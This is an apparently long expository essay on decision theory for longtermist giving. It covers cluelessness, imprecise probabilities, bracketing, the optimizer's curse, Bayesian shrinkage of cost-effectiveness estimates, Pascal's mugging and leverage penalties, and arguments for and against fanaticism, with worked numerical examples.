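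*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Purely simple cases are certainly hard to find. Helping old people across roads, for example, presumably has some systematic effect on how long they live, and perhaps on how strangers treat one another.

Greaves notes that everyday decisions, such as whether to have children or which job to take, also involve reasons that nobody knows how to weigh. Most people make these decisions without much distress. She leaves open whether altruists who feel paralysed are overreacting or their unease has a different source.

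### An interval for the risk reduction

Mogensen thinks that the evidence about long-term effects is too poor to support exact probabilities. He suggests that a rational donor may have imprecise probabilities, represented by a set of probability functions that are all compatible with her evidence. The functions give different values for d, so d has a range. He considers the maximality rule, under which she should prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set.

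Suppose V is 10^16 and a bednet programme saves 1,000 lives directly. The donor's functions put the programme's d anywhere from −2 × 10^-12 to 3 × 10^-12. She could instead give to a charity that grants wishes to sick children, and for simplicity we can give that charity a value of zero. The bednets are then worth between

−20,000 + 1,000 = −19,000 lives and 30,000 + 1,000 = 31,000 lives.

Neither charity is better on every function, so the donor may choose either. The two are incomparable, not equally good. If they were equally good, saving ten more lives would make the bednets better, but it only changes the range to between −18,990 and 31,010, so neither charity is better on every function. They are incomparable because V is so large. If V were below 5 × 10^14, the bednets would be better on every function.

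Overlapping intervals do not always make actions incomparable. The asteroid survey's d might lie between 1 × 10^-8 and 3 × 10^-8, and the laboratory's between 2 × 10^-8 and 4 × 10^-8. If the laboratory's d is higher by 10^-8 on each function, the laboratory is still clearly better, so the donor has to compare the two actions on one function at a time.

Mogensen concludes that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on an average wish. He doubts that existential-risk projects will do much better, since there is little good evidence that they achieve their aims. He admits that he relies on intuition, not proof, for the claim that the probabilities must be so widely spread. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are right, although he doesn't know how to defend them.

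The maximality rule can permit people to pass up a certain gain. Adam Elga described two bets, which we can adapt to the weather. The first pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, but under the maximality rule, someone whose probability of rain ranges from 30% to 70% may decline each bet. One alternative is to judge every action by its lowest expected value. That would require the donor in the earlier example to choose the wishes over the bednets, and Mogensen thinks that rationality cannot demand such pessimism.

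In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for replies to cluelessness, which attracted 76 essays. One prizewinner, Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that adding or removing a single extreme probability function can reverse the maximality rule's verdict, although nobody knows exactly where the set of functions ends. Vinding's graded alternative divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by the sum of their half-widths, according to comments by Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, in Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026).

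For the bednets, the midpoint is 6,000 and the half-width 25,000, which gives a score of 0.24, so they beat the wishes. Clifton worries that the ends of the ranges are too vague even for this rule. If the lowest d is −5 × 10^-12 instead of −2 × 10^-12, the bednets' range runs from −49,000 to 31,000 and the score becomes about −0.23. The graded rule's result changes less abruptly, but it still depends on the ends of the ranges.

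Elliott Thornley's winning essay narrows the options in a different way. Suppose action A is worth 10 on one probability function and 0 on another, action B is worth 0 and 10, and action C is worth 4 on both. C is not the best action on either function, yet the maximality rule permits it. Tossing a coin between A and B is worth 5 on both functions, so the donor has good reason to rule out C, though this still leaves her with A and B. Clifton thinks being best on one function is weak support for an action that may look terrible on another.

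### Precise best guesses

A donor could avoid incomparability by assigning an exact probability to every possibility. Greaves calls this the orthodox response and says it may be correct. If we adopt the credences that seem most reasonable, expected values exist and consequences can guide our choices as usual. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, another EA Forum post, takes this view and adds that the arguments for cluelessness would apply equally to decisions about one's own interests. Elga's bets also support it, because whatever exact probability a person gives to rain, at least one of the bets has a positive expected value, so she will not decline both.

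*Should you go with your best guess* argues against requiring precise beliefs. We may have no reason to think that an intervention is good for the far future, or bad, or exactly neutral. Someone forced to name a number can always do so, but the evidence may not favour that number over nearby ones.

This matters most when the stakes are large. In the first example of this section, a donor whose best guess is a 51% chance of helping values the project at 2 × 10^8 lives, and a donor whose best guess is 49% values it at −2 × 10^8. Two reasonable people could easily differ by that much after reading the same evidence. Precise guesses do produce a decision, but its quality depends on a difference of two percentage points that neither of them can defend. (A donor who picks whichever project has the highest guess has a further reason to distrust it.)

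### Actions with a clear sign

Another reply is that some actions are clearly good for the long-term future, even if the probabilities are imprecise. Christian Tarsney has modelled the epistemic challenge to longtermism, which is that we may be unable to predict how our actions will affect the distant future. Kollin and colleagues cite his work for the reply that some events, such as extinction, lock in an outcome and so make the later future much more predictable.

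As with the world government, how long an effect lasts depends on how likely unrelated events are to wipe it out, and a lock-in can protect it from those events. But a lasting effect is valuable only if it is good, and someone with sign uncertainty is unsure whether it is.

Greaves and MacAskill think it would be unreasonable to estimate, as a single best guess, that work on risks from artificial intelligence saves only 0.001 lives per $100. They also think, though they find this less clear, that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one that implies such a low figure. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified. They argue that even if we know extinction is bad, the path from a donation to preventing extinction is complex, and the donation may backfire.

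How convincing this is depends on the project. A nuclear treaty affects the risk through the reactions of rival governments, which could raise or lower it. An asteroid survey lowers the risk more simply, by finding dangerous objects in time. Its spending and staff will also have indirect effects, but if these change the risk by no more than a few parts in 10^12, as in the bednet example, they cannot outweigh a direct d of 10^-8. The bednets have no such direct effect on the risk, so complex cluelessness can be a more serious problem for a malaria charity than for an existential-risk project whose direct effect is well established.

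### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni's argument, which the 2026 competition invited people to attack, is based on unawareness. People know they have failed to think of many ways the future could go and many ways their actions could affect it. According to Clifton, the argument includes a rule that we should prefer one action to another only if we expect an idealised version of ourselves to prefer it. DiGiovanni concludes that we are never justified in preferring one action to another on the basis of all their consequences.

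One can represent the missing possibilities by a catch-all proposition, roughly "something I have not thought of". Suppose a donor gives the catch-all a probability of 10%. In the cases she has thought of, a project lowers the risk by 10^-8. In the others, she can say only that its effect lies between −10^-7 and 10^-7. Its overall d then lies between

0.9 × 10^-8 − 0.1 × 10^-7 = −10^-9 and 0.9 × 10^-8 + 0.1 × 10^-7 = 1.9 × 10^-8.

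The known effects are all good, but the total could be positive or negative. Kollin and colleagues think there is no principled way to choose the probability of the catch-all, which widens the range further.

An obvious reply is that unknown possibilities are a case of simple cluelessness. A donor who has no idea what they are has no more reason to expect them to favour the project than to count against it, so she can give them an expected effect of zero. DiGiovanni's opponents need this symmetry to be nearly exact when V is large. It seems reasonable when the donor knows nothing about the possibilities, but she often knows something. If similar projects have repeatedly had unexpected side effects, that record is evidence about the next surprise, and it may favour one side.

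The competition did not settle the matter. According to Aldred and Tremlett, the judges (Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni) saw some promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds, and they reserved a prize of up to $50,000 for a better answer. All three had argued for cluelessness in print, so they may have been hard to persuade.

### Leaving out what one cannot assess

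Kollin and colleagues accept that the long-term effects are often indeterminate, but think that a donor can still choose by bracketing them, or leaving them out of the comparison. In their simplified version of Mogensen's example, a donor can either pay for bednets that would save one child or grant another child's wish, and future people count as a single beneficiary. Saving the child is worth 10 and granting the wish 1. Future people get −100 if humanity depletes its resources and 50 if it does not. The probability of depletion is 30% if the donor grants the wish and somewhere between 30% and 80% if she pays for bednets.

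The wish then has an expected value of 6, and the bednets are worth anything from −60 to 15. But the uncertainty concerns only future people, and leaving them out of the calculation favors the bednets by 10 to 1.

The most direct method, bottom-up bracketing, ignores each person for whom it is unclear which action is better. It can go badly wrong. Take two actions and three people, and suppose that nobody can say anything about the probability that a certain event occurs:

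| | If the event occurs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Action B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

The numbers are the benefits to the first, second and third person. B's benefits total 20 whatever happens, and A's total 11. But for each of the second and third people, the better action depends on the event, so bottom-up bracketing leaves them both out and recommends A because it is better for the first person.

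Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which uses the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here, that group is all three people, and the method favors B. The method can still rank actions in a circle, with X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. They show that someone who plans ahead suitably can avoid losing value through a series of such choices, though they suspect that their version handles new information badly.

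They expect bracketing to favour work with clear near-term benefits. It does not rule out work on existential risk, because a catastrophe would also kill people alive today. But a donor who leaves out future generations gives up nearly all of V. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, bednets then do about three times as much good as work on existential risk. If the donor cannot tell whether a project raises or lowers the risk this century, its effect on living people is also unclear.

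DiGiovanni doubts that the best-supported forms of bracketing will give much guidance. Bednets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and it is unclear how to weigh the benefits against the harms. A more basic objection to bracketing is that ignoring an effect does not make it small, so the donor who buys the bednets may still be raising the risk of extinction.

### Whether survival is good in expectation

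Everything so far has assumed that it is good for humanity to survive. Some people doubt this, and their doubt applies even to an action that is certain to lower the risk of extinction. The doubt is about extinction rather than existential risk in general, because a permanent tyranny full of suffering is also an existential catastrophe, and it can happen only if humanity survives.

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of 10^16 good lives and a 10% chance of 10^17 lives that are as bad as the others are good. The expected value of survival is

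0.9 × 10^16 − 0.1 × 10^17 = −10^15.

An action that lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-8 is then as bad as the loss of 10 million good lives.

Pessimists suggest several ways survival could lead to so much suffering. Humans might settle other planets and take wild animals with them, many of which may have lives dominated by hunger, disease and fear. They might create vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer, without noticing or caring. The value of survival also depends on what would happen if humanity died out. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave the suffering of wild animals in place and remove the only species that might one day relieve it. If another civilisation later took humanity's place and did half as much good, extinction would lose only half the value of the future.

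The main reason for optimism is that people try to create things they value, while very few want to create suffering for its own sake. The best and worst futures, in which someone deliberately uses enormous resources for good or for harm, probably affect the expected value most. If such good futures have a probability of 20% and equally extreme bad ones a probability of 1%, survival is good in expectation unless a unit of suffering counts for more than 20 units of happiness. But these probabilities are invented, and people can cause enormous suffering even when that isn't their goal, as factory farming shows.

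Some people think that no amount of happiness could make up for a week of the worst possible torture. If they are right, any increase in the chance of such torture outweighs the good futures, however large, much as any chance of salvation outweighs earthly goods for Pascal.

The two kinds of sign uncertainty multiply. Suppose the donor in the first example is only 60% sure that survival is good, and thinks it is equally bad otherwise. If this is independent of whether the project works, the expected value falls from 2 × 10^9 to 4 × 10^8 lives. If she thinks survival is more likely to be bad than good, the expected value is negative.

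Optimists can add that people who survive may learn whether their future is likely to be good and change course if it is not, whereas extinction is permanent. This gives some reason to prefer survival while that is uncertain. But the argument works only if people who care about suffering still have the power to change course, and in many of the worst futures they would not.

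## Why the highest estimates tend to be too high

A donor looking for the project that reduces risk the most has to rely on estimates of d, because nobody can observe d. Suppose 1,000 projects ask her for money and, unknown to anyone, none of them changes the risk. Each estimate of d contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10^-9, as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will then be about 3.2 × 10^-9 on average. If V is 10^16, she would expect the project with that estimate to save 32 million lives, although it would save none. Every estimate was honest and unbiased, but by choosing the highest she also chose one of the largest errors.

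The option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to rank first if its value has been overestimated. This is called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who rank options by estimated value and take the estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed. The table shows the size of the effect for three options whose true values are equally far apart, when each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1.

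| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. An error in their simulation had put the disappointment at 0.22 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 2, less than half the corrected values.

The optimizer's curse is strongest when there are many options and the errors are large compared with the real differences between the options. With 30 equally good options, the highest estimate is on average about two standard deviations of the error too high. Existential-risk projects seem very prone to it, since donors can choose among many projects and check hardly any of the estimates.

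An option with an inflated estimate can still be the best one. When the gap is 1, the donor is disappointed on average but picks the best option nearly three times in four. The inflation is a bigger problem when she compares the option with the highest estimate to something people have measured far better, such as bednets.

### Combining an estimate with a prior

Even a single estimate that nobody selected may need correcting. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised donors who treat a rough calculation as the expected value of a donation. An estimate is unbiased if repeated estimates of the same project would average out at the true value. Projects with an unbiased estimate of 1,000 lives saved may still save fewer on average, because if projects that good are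 rare, most such estimates will belong to worse projects that were greatly overestimated by chance.

Karnofsky's everyday example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. BeerAdvocate, a beer-review site, dealt with the problem by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. On that formula, three reviews of 5 produce a score of

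(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97,

while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70. The ten extra reviews act as a prior, which is what someone believes about an option before seeing the estimate.

For charities, Karnofsky proposed a prior and an error that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let the prior have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and let the estimate be x, with an error whose standard deviation is σ. Bayes's rule then gives a new normal distribution with

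mean = (x/σ² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²) and variance = 1 / (1/σ² + 1/τ²).

The mean is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior, and the less reliable of the two gets less weight.

Karnofsky applied this to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the prior for an action's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in suitable units. If someone claims that the action is worth x, and the error in that claim has a standard deviation of x, the corrected value is x/(x² + 1). A claim of 1 is corrected to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of a million to about a millionth. A donor who gave the claim of a million a 0.01% chance of being exactly right, and otherwise valued the action at zero, would think she was being cautious but would still value the action at 100.

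Several readers, including Toby Ord, objected that the post treated two questions as one: whether to maximise expected value and how to calculate it. The formula does produce an expected value, so Ord is right that it gives no reason to stop maximising expected value. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, replied that expected value may be the right goal but is often a poor working method, because it is too hard to compute explicitly. He thought rules of thumb and intuition tend to be more reliable, though Karnofsky admitted that a formula is easier to check than an intuition.

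### How a correction reverses a ranking

Estimates for long shots often differ by many powers of ten, so the formula is easier to apply to the exponents. Suppose a typical project saves one life (10^0) for a given sum, and the prior for the exponent has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then about 95% of projects save between 0.01 and 100 lives for that sum.

Option A has an estimate of 10^10 lives with an error of 3 powers of ten. Option B has an estimate of 10^3 lives with an error of half a power of ten. For A, the corrected exponent has

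mean = (10/9) / (1/9 + 1) = 1.0 and variance = 1 / (1/9 + 1) = 0.9.

For B, where σ² is 0.25, it has

mean = (3/0.25) / (1/0.25 + 1) = 2.4 and variance = 1 / (1/0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

These means are not yet the expected numbers of lives. A project with an even chance of saving 1 life or 100 has an average exponent of 1, but it saves 50.5 lives in expectation, not 10, because the better outcome adds so much. The remaining uncertainty therefore raises the expected value. For an exponent with mean m and variance s², the expected value is

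10^(m + (ln 10 / 2)s²), or about 10^(m + 1.15s²).

For A this is 10^(1.0 + 1.04), or about 109 lives. For B it is 10^(2.4 + 0.23), or about 427 lives. B is therefore about four times better, although A's raw estimate was ten million times higher.

Without the extra term, B would have looked 25 times better. So the correction discounts A for its unreliability but still counts the small chance that it is extremely good.

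### How much the answer depends on the prior

If A and B had equally large errors, the correction would shrink both estimates towards the same prior by the same rule, so the higher one would stay higher. A donor choosing among equally speculative projects should therefore expect less from the top project than its estimate, but has no reason to pick another. The ranking can change when one estimate is much less reliable than the other, or when the projects need different priors.

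A's defeat also depends on how widely the donor thinks projects differ:

| Standard deviation of the prior, in powers of ten | A's corrected value | B's corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^0.55 | 10^1.64 |
| 1 | 10^2.04 | 10^2.63 |
| 1.2 | 10^2.81 | 10^2.80 |
| 2 | 10^6.27 | 10^3.09 |

The first row fits Tomasik's suspicion that charities rarely differ by more than a factor of 100. In the last row, A is about 1,500 times better than B. The two tie at a standard deviation of about 1.2, and few donors could be confident that the right figure is 1 rather than 1.5.

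A donor who hedges between priors can also choose A. Suppose she gives 99% to the prior with a standard deviation of 1 and 1% to one with a standard deviation of 3. An estimate of 10^10 is less surprising on the wider prior, so it raises that prior's probability to about 6.5%. On the wider prior A is worth about 10^10.2 lives, so its expected value across both priors is about 10^9 lives, against about 500 for B. B comes out ahead only if she is very sure that the wider prior is wrong. Chappell's point that a small credence in huge stakes can dominate an average therefore also applies to the correction.

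Priors with heavier tails, which give more probability to extreme values, shrink high estimates less. If the prior chance that a project saves more than N lives falls in proportion to 1/N, and the estimate has an error of one power of ten, the corrected value of a high estimate is about a fourteenth of the estimate, however high it is. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 roughly halves the exponent instead. An estimate of 10^20 becomes about 10^18.8 with the first prior and about 10^10.6 with the second.

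Ord told Karnofsky that a normal or log-normal prior (one that is normal on the scale of exponents) is wrong for Pascal's mugger. He thought such a prior was only a useful approximation even for health programmes in poor countries, since some do net harm and others save as much money as they cost. The example above also leaves out projects that do harm by raising the risk, because a power of ten can never be negative.

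A log-normal prior also fails to stop a mugger who names a bigger number. If A's estimate rose from 10^10 to 10^16 and its error stayed at 3 powers of ten, its corrected value would slightly exceed B's. Karnofsky's formula stops the mugger because it assumes that the error grows as fast as the claim. That assumption is plausible for a stranger's promise, but a donor would have to defend it separately for a calculation about pandemics.

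David Barry, another commenter, showed how much the prior matters for an ordinary charity. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that it described one of the best 5% of charities doing this work. A typical charity then spends about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. The starting estimate of a donor who knew nothing else about a particular charity would therefore vary 17-fold depending on which spread the donor assumed.

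One can sometimes estimate the prior from the options themselves. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which can do this, and so did an article by the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues that appeared a year later, as he recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). For example, if a group of estimates has a standard deviation of 1.25 powers of ten and their errors have one of 0.75, the true values have one of

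√(1.25² − 0.75²) = 1.

To correct for these errors, a donor has to know how large they are. People usually learn this by comparing past estimates with results, and health charities produce some results that can be used this way.

GiveWell's experience suggests that errors in cost-effectiveness estimates tend to make charities look better than they are. In 2010 William MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, defended a deworming charity with a published figure of $3.40 per year of healthy life. The charity spent 74% of its money on deworming programmes, so he assumed that the rest was wasted and raised the cost to $4.60. This adjustment allowed for waste but not for errors in the $3.40 figure. Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that the more GiveWell examined such estimates, the more unwarranted optimism it found, and GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reported major problems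 in one of the most prominent sources of these estimates. This is one organisation's impression of its own work, so it supports a sceptical prior but doesn't establish how sceptical that prior should be.

### A penalty for claims of great influence

Hanson's answer to Pascal's mugger also amounts to a prior, in which the probability of being able to affect N people falls roughly as 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Counting how many people could be in such a position gives a better reason for the penalty than wanting to avoid paying the mugger. But this counts only people, and Bostrom's mugger offered the happy days to Pascal alone. To cover that case, the penalty has to count moments of experience as well.

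In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) objected that someone who accepted the penalty might be unable to learn that she had unusual influence. His mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10^100). The victim gives this a probability of one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky, revealing himself at a keyboard, but she still refuses, because no human experience could be strong enough evidence to overcome such long odds. Later, a colleague shows her a simple theory of dark energy that fits every observation. If the theory is true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and people alive today could prevent that by destroying civilisation. Because this would give them such vast influence, she has to reject the theory, however good the evidence.

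The difficulty is much smaller for the stakes in arguments about existential risk. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life and that about 10^11 people have lived on Earth so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of these early, influential people at around 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds, and the eyes send the brain around a million bits a second. If only people on early Earth have experiences like hers, a person can tell that she is one of them by looking around the room. A donor can therefore accept Hanson's principle and still believe that her generation can affect an enormous future.

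A sceptic can answer that people would have the same experiences even if humanity were about to die out. Suppose the donor regards herself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. She would then be very unlikely to be among the first 10^11 people if the future is huge, but certain to be among them if no one else will be born. Her early birth is therefore evidence for a short future, by about as large a factor as the one she has just overcome. This is the doomsday argument, and philosophers disagree about whether she should regard herself as a random draw. In his reply, Yudkowsky assumes that the future is large and considers only where in it she is.

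He also noticed that the penalty lets evidence count after all. Before the sky opens, the offer to save N lives is worth

(1/N) × N = 1 life.

Suppose the victim sees the sky open, which is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if the mugger is lying. The probability that the mugger is honest then rises to about 10^9/N. With N lives at stake, the offer has an expected value of about a billion lives, so she should pay. Because N cancels, the value of the offer depends only on the strength of the evidence.

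This is a sensible way to behave, but Yudkowsky was uneasy about the belief behind it, since the victim pays while almost certain that the money will do no good. He would conclude that his prior had been wrong if the sky really opened, but not merely because someone asked him to imagine it opening.

The first calculation is also flawed because, with a penalty of exactly 1/N, she would pay any stranger who told such a story. One life for five dollars is 800 times cheaper than saving a life with bednets. Yudkowsky therefore combines this penalty with the usual one for complexity. If the story takes 100 bits to describe, its probability falls by a further factor of 2^100, and the offer is worth far less than a cent. He called the combination his best current idea and said the problem was wide open.

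An EA Forum post, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defends priors that penalise large payoffs as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger. It concedes that some long shots are still worth taking if credences fall slowly enough as payoffs grow, and that evidence can override the penalty. Both results seem right for existential risk. A donor with good evidence about a pandemic programme should not have to dismiss it just because its payoff is large.

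### When the sum has no answer

If the possible payoffs have no upper limit, an expected value may not exist. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for an agent that enters a number into an unknown machine and receives another number back. The agent has tried a few inputs, and it gives some probability to every rule that fits the results and that a computer program could follow. Its utility depends on the machine's output and has no bound.

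The proof compares how fast payoffs grow with how fast probabilities shrink. List all possible programs, and let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for an input the agent has not tried. For any function that a computer can calculate, B exceeds it infinitely often. De Blanc assumes that the probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function allows. For each j, he then constructs a rule that agrees with everything the agent has seen and has a payoff of at least B(j) in size for the new input. Infinitely often, that payoff is larger than one divided by the rule's probability, so

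probability × size of payoff ≥ 1

for infinitely many rules. A sum with infinitely many such terms never settles on a finite value. A bounded utility function always gives a finite expected utility, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about its whole sequence of perceptions. If the agent's utility has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest remedy. Alternatively, the agent could consider fewer hypotheses, have a utility function that no program can calculate, or care about something other than its own perceptions. The last option means the theorem no longer applies, but it does not guarantee a finite expected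 utility.

Yudkowsky's combined penalty escapes by a different route. If a hypothesis takes k bits to describe and lets the agent affect N people, it contributes at most

2^-k × (1/N) × N = 2^-k

to the expected value. With a suitable way of writing programs, these contributions add up to no more than 1. The probabilities now shrink too fast for de Blanc's theorem to apply, because N can grow as fast as B does. With the leverage penalty alone, each hypothesis would contribute 1 and the total would be infinite.

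The expected value of an asteroid survey is still defined if the donor is certain that the future cannot hold more than, say, 10^52 lives. But if she gives even a tiny probability to every computable account of physics, she cannot be certain of any limit. The expected value may then depend on scenarios far stranger than an asteroid impact, unless she bounds her utility, adopts a prior like Yudkowsky's or ignores sufficiently small probabilities.

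## Whether tiny probabilities deserve full weight

A donor may trust every figure in an expected-value calculation and still refuse to give up a certain good for a prize she will almost certainly never win. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines fanaticism as the thesis that, for any probability p above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value W such that a probability p of W, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. If fanaticism is true, some prize is large enough that the donor would be wrong to refuse it.

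His example is a choice between two charities to receive a $2,000 gift. Giving to the first would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The second studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future, and has a tiny chance of allowing vast numbers of blissful lives to exist then. If fanaticism is true, funding the research is better when the number of those lives is large enough, though still finite, even if the gift has only a 1 in 10^100 chance of making them possible.

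Someone who denies fanaticism holds that for at least one p and one v, no prize is large enough. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) uses "anti-fanaticism" for the stronger thesis that rationality requires people to prefer the certain good in some such cases. He uses "permissivism" for the view that rationality requires neither attitude.

Fanaticism does not determine how large the prize must be. The table shows how many lives a gamble with a 1 in 100 million chance of success must save, if it succeeds, to beat saving 100 lives for certain.

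| Utility of saving n lives | Prize needed | Fanatical? |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10^10 | yes |
| square root of n | 10^18 | yes |
| ln(1 + n) | a number with about 200 million digits | yes |
| n / (n + 1,000) | no prize is enough | no |
| n / (n + 10^30) | about 10^10 | no |

If V is 10^16 lives, the long shot loses on the square-root scale, which is fanatical, and wins on the last scale, which is not. So the stakes argument could still hold if fanaticism were refuted, and proving fanaticism would not be enough to establish the argument.

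### From certainty to one in a million

One argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) present it as a story about a dying person who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, which looks like an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

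| Trades | Years of life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 1/2 |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | about 1/100 |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | about 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade seems to be an improvement, yet anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above any sure thing, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid theory implies that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight". On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C although A is not better than C. If a theory is not timid, a large enough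 increase in the prize can always outweigh a slight fall in its probability. Starting from a sure thing, a finite number of these trades can reach any probability above zero, and each trade is an improvement. If the theory is also transitive, the final prospect is better than the sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

A bounded utility function makes a person timid. Suppose that y extra years have a utility of y/(y + 100). She accepts five trades, which leave her with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. Those years already have a utility of just over 0.999, and the maximum is 1, so she will not let the probability fall by another 0.1%, however many years she is offered.

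Wilkinson accepts that some people will find this less strange than fanaticism. He gives little weight to the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million. But the devil's trades also rely on intuitions about probability, and the later trades involve prizes that nobody can imagine.

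### Arguments from scale and distant events

Wilkinson therefore offers further arguments, one of which relies on Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every payoff in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. Bounded utility violates it. If saving n people has utility n/(n + 1,000), a 50% chance of saving 250 people is better than saving 100 for certain, since half of 0.2 is more than 0.091. But if the numbers of people are 100 times larger, saving 10,000 for certain is much better than a 50% chance of saving 25,000. Wilkinson finds this indefensible if every life adds the same value. A defender of bounded utility can reply that she values every life equally but cares more about avoiding a terrible result than about improving a good one.

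A theory can respect Scale Independence and avoid fanaticism by ignoring probabilities below a cut-off. But then a tiny drop in probability, from just above the cut-off to just below it, outweighs any increase in the prize. With a cut-off of one in a million, a chance just above it of curing one headache is better than a chance just below it of saving a trillion lives.

His next argument adapts an old objection about ancient Egypt. Suppose that a ministry values outcomes on the scale n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of good lives there have ever been. If there had been no good lives so far, it would save 100 people for certain rather than take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million. If there had been a billion, the curve would be almost straight over the relevant range, and the gamble would be about ten times better. So the ministry would have to study ancient history before it could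 choose a health project. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* makes a similar point about a planet 500 light years away. It derives fanaticism from the principles that uncertainty about such a place should not affect our choices and that a higher chance of more good things is better than a lower chance of fewer.

A theory might avoid the Egyptian problem by leaving out everything the choice cannot affect. Wilkinson then raises the Indology Objection. If the ministry is uncertain enough about how much good there was in ancient India, the long shot can give a better chance of reaching any given level of total value, so the ministry should prefer it. Yet the ministry knows that it would prefer the safe bet if it learned the true figure, whatever it is.

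Tarsney considers a different argument the most compelling. Suppose a lottery has a million equally likely numbers, each of which would bring a different group of happy people into existence. Creating any one of these groups would do more good than a particular safe bet, so the lottery is sure to beat the safe bet. A second lottery creates all million groups if number 1 comes up, and none of them otherwise. In both lotteries, every possible person has a 1 in a million chance of the same life. If only each person's chances matter, the two lotteries are equally good, so a 1 in a million chance of creating all the groups also beats the safe bet.

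Tarsney rejects the idea that only each person's chances matter. In his example, a black hole will destroy the Earth in 50 years, and humanity can build one of two spacecraft, each of which will work only if a particular theory of physics is true. The theories are equally likely, but if the first is true, the universe contains millions of other civilisations, and if the second is true, humanity is probably alone. Everyone has the same chances whichever craft humanity builds. Tarsney still thinks it reasonable to prefer the craft that works if the second theory is true, because building it makes it much more likely that there will be life somewhere.

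Jeffrey Sanford Russell examined Wilkinson's Indology argument and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas, and found neither persuasive as it stands, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism when a prospect can have infinitely many outcomes. Restricting those principles to finite cases rescues the arguments, but anyone who does this has to explain why principles that seemed obvious should not also apply to infinite cases.

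### A money pump for fanatics

The St Petersburg game shows how this conflict arises. In a version called Green, the prizes are 2 lives saved, 4, 8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so a person who maximises expected value prefers it to saving any particular number of lives. Tarsney shows that fanatics who do not maximise expected value face the same problem, because for a fanatic there is always a prize large enough to build such a game.

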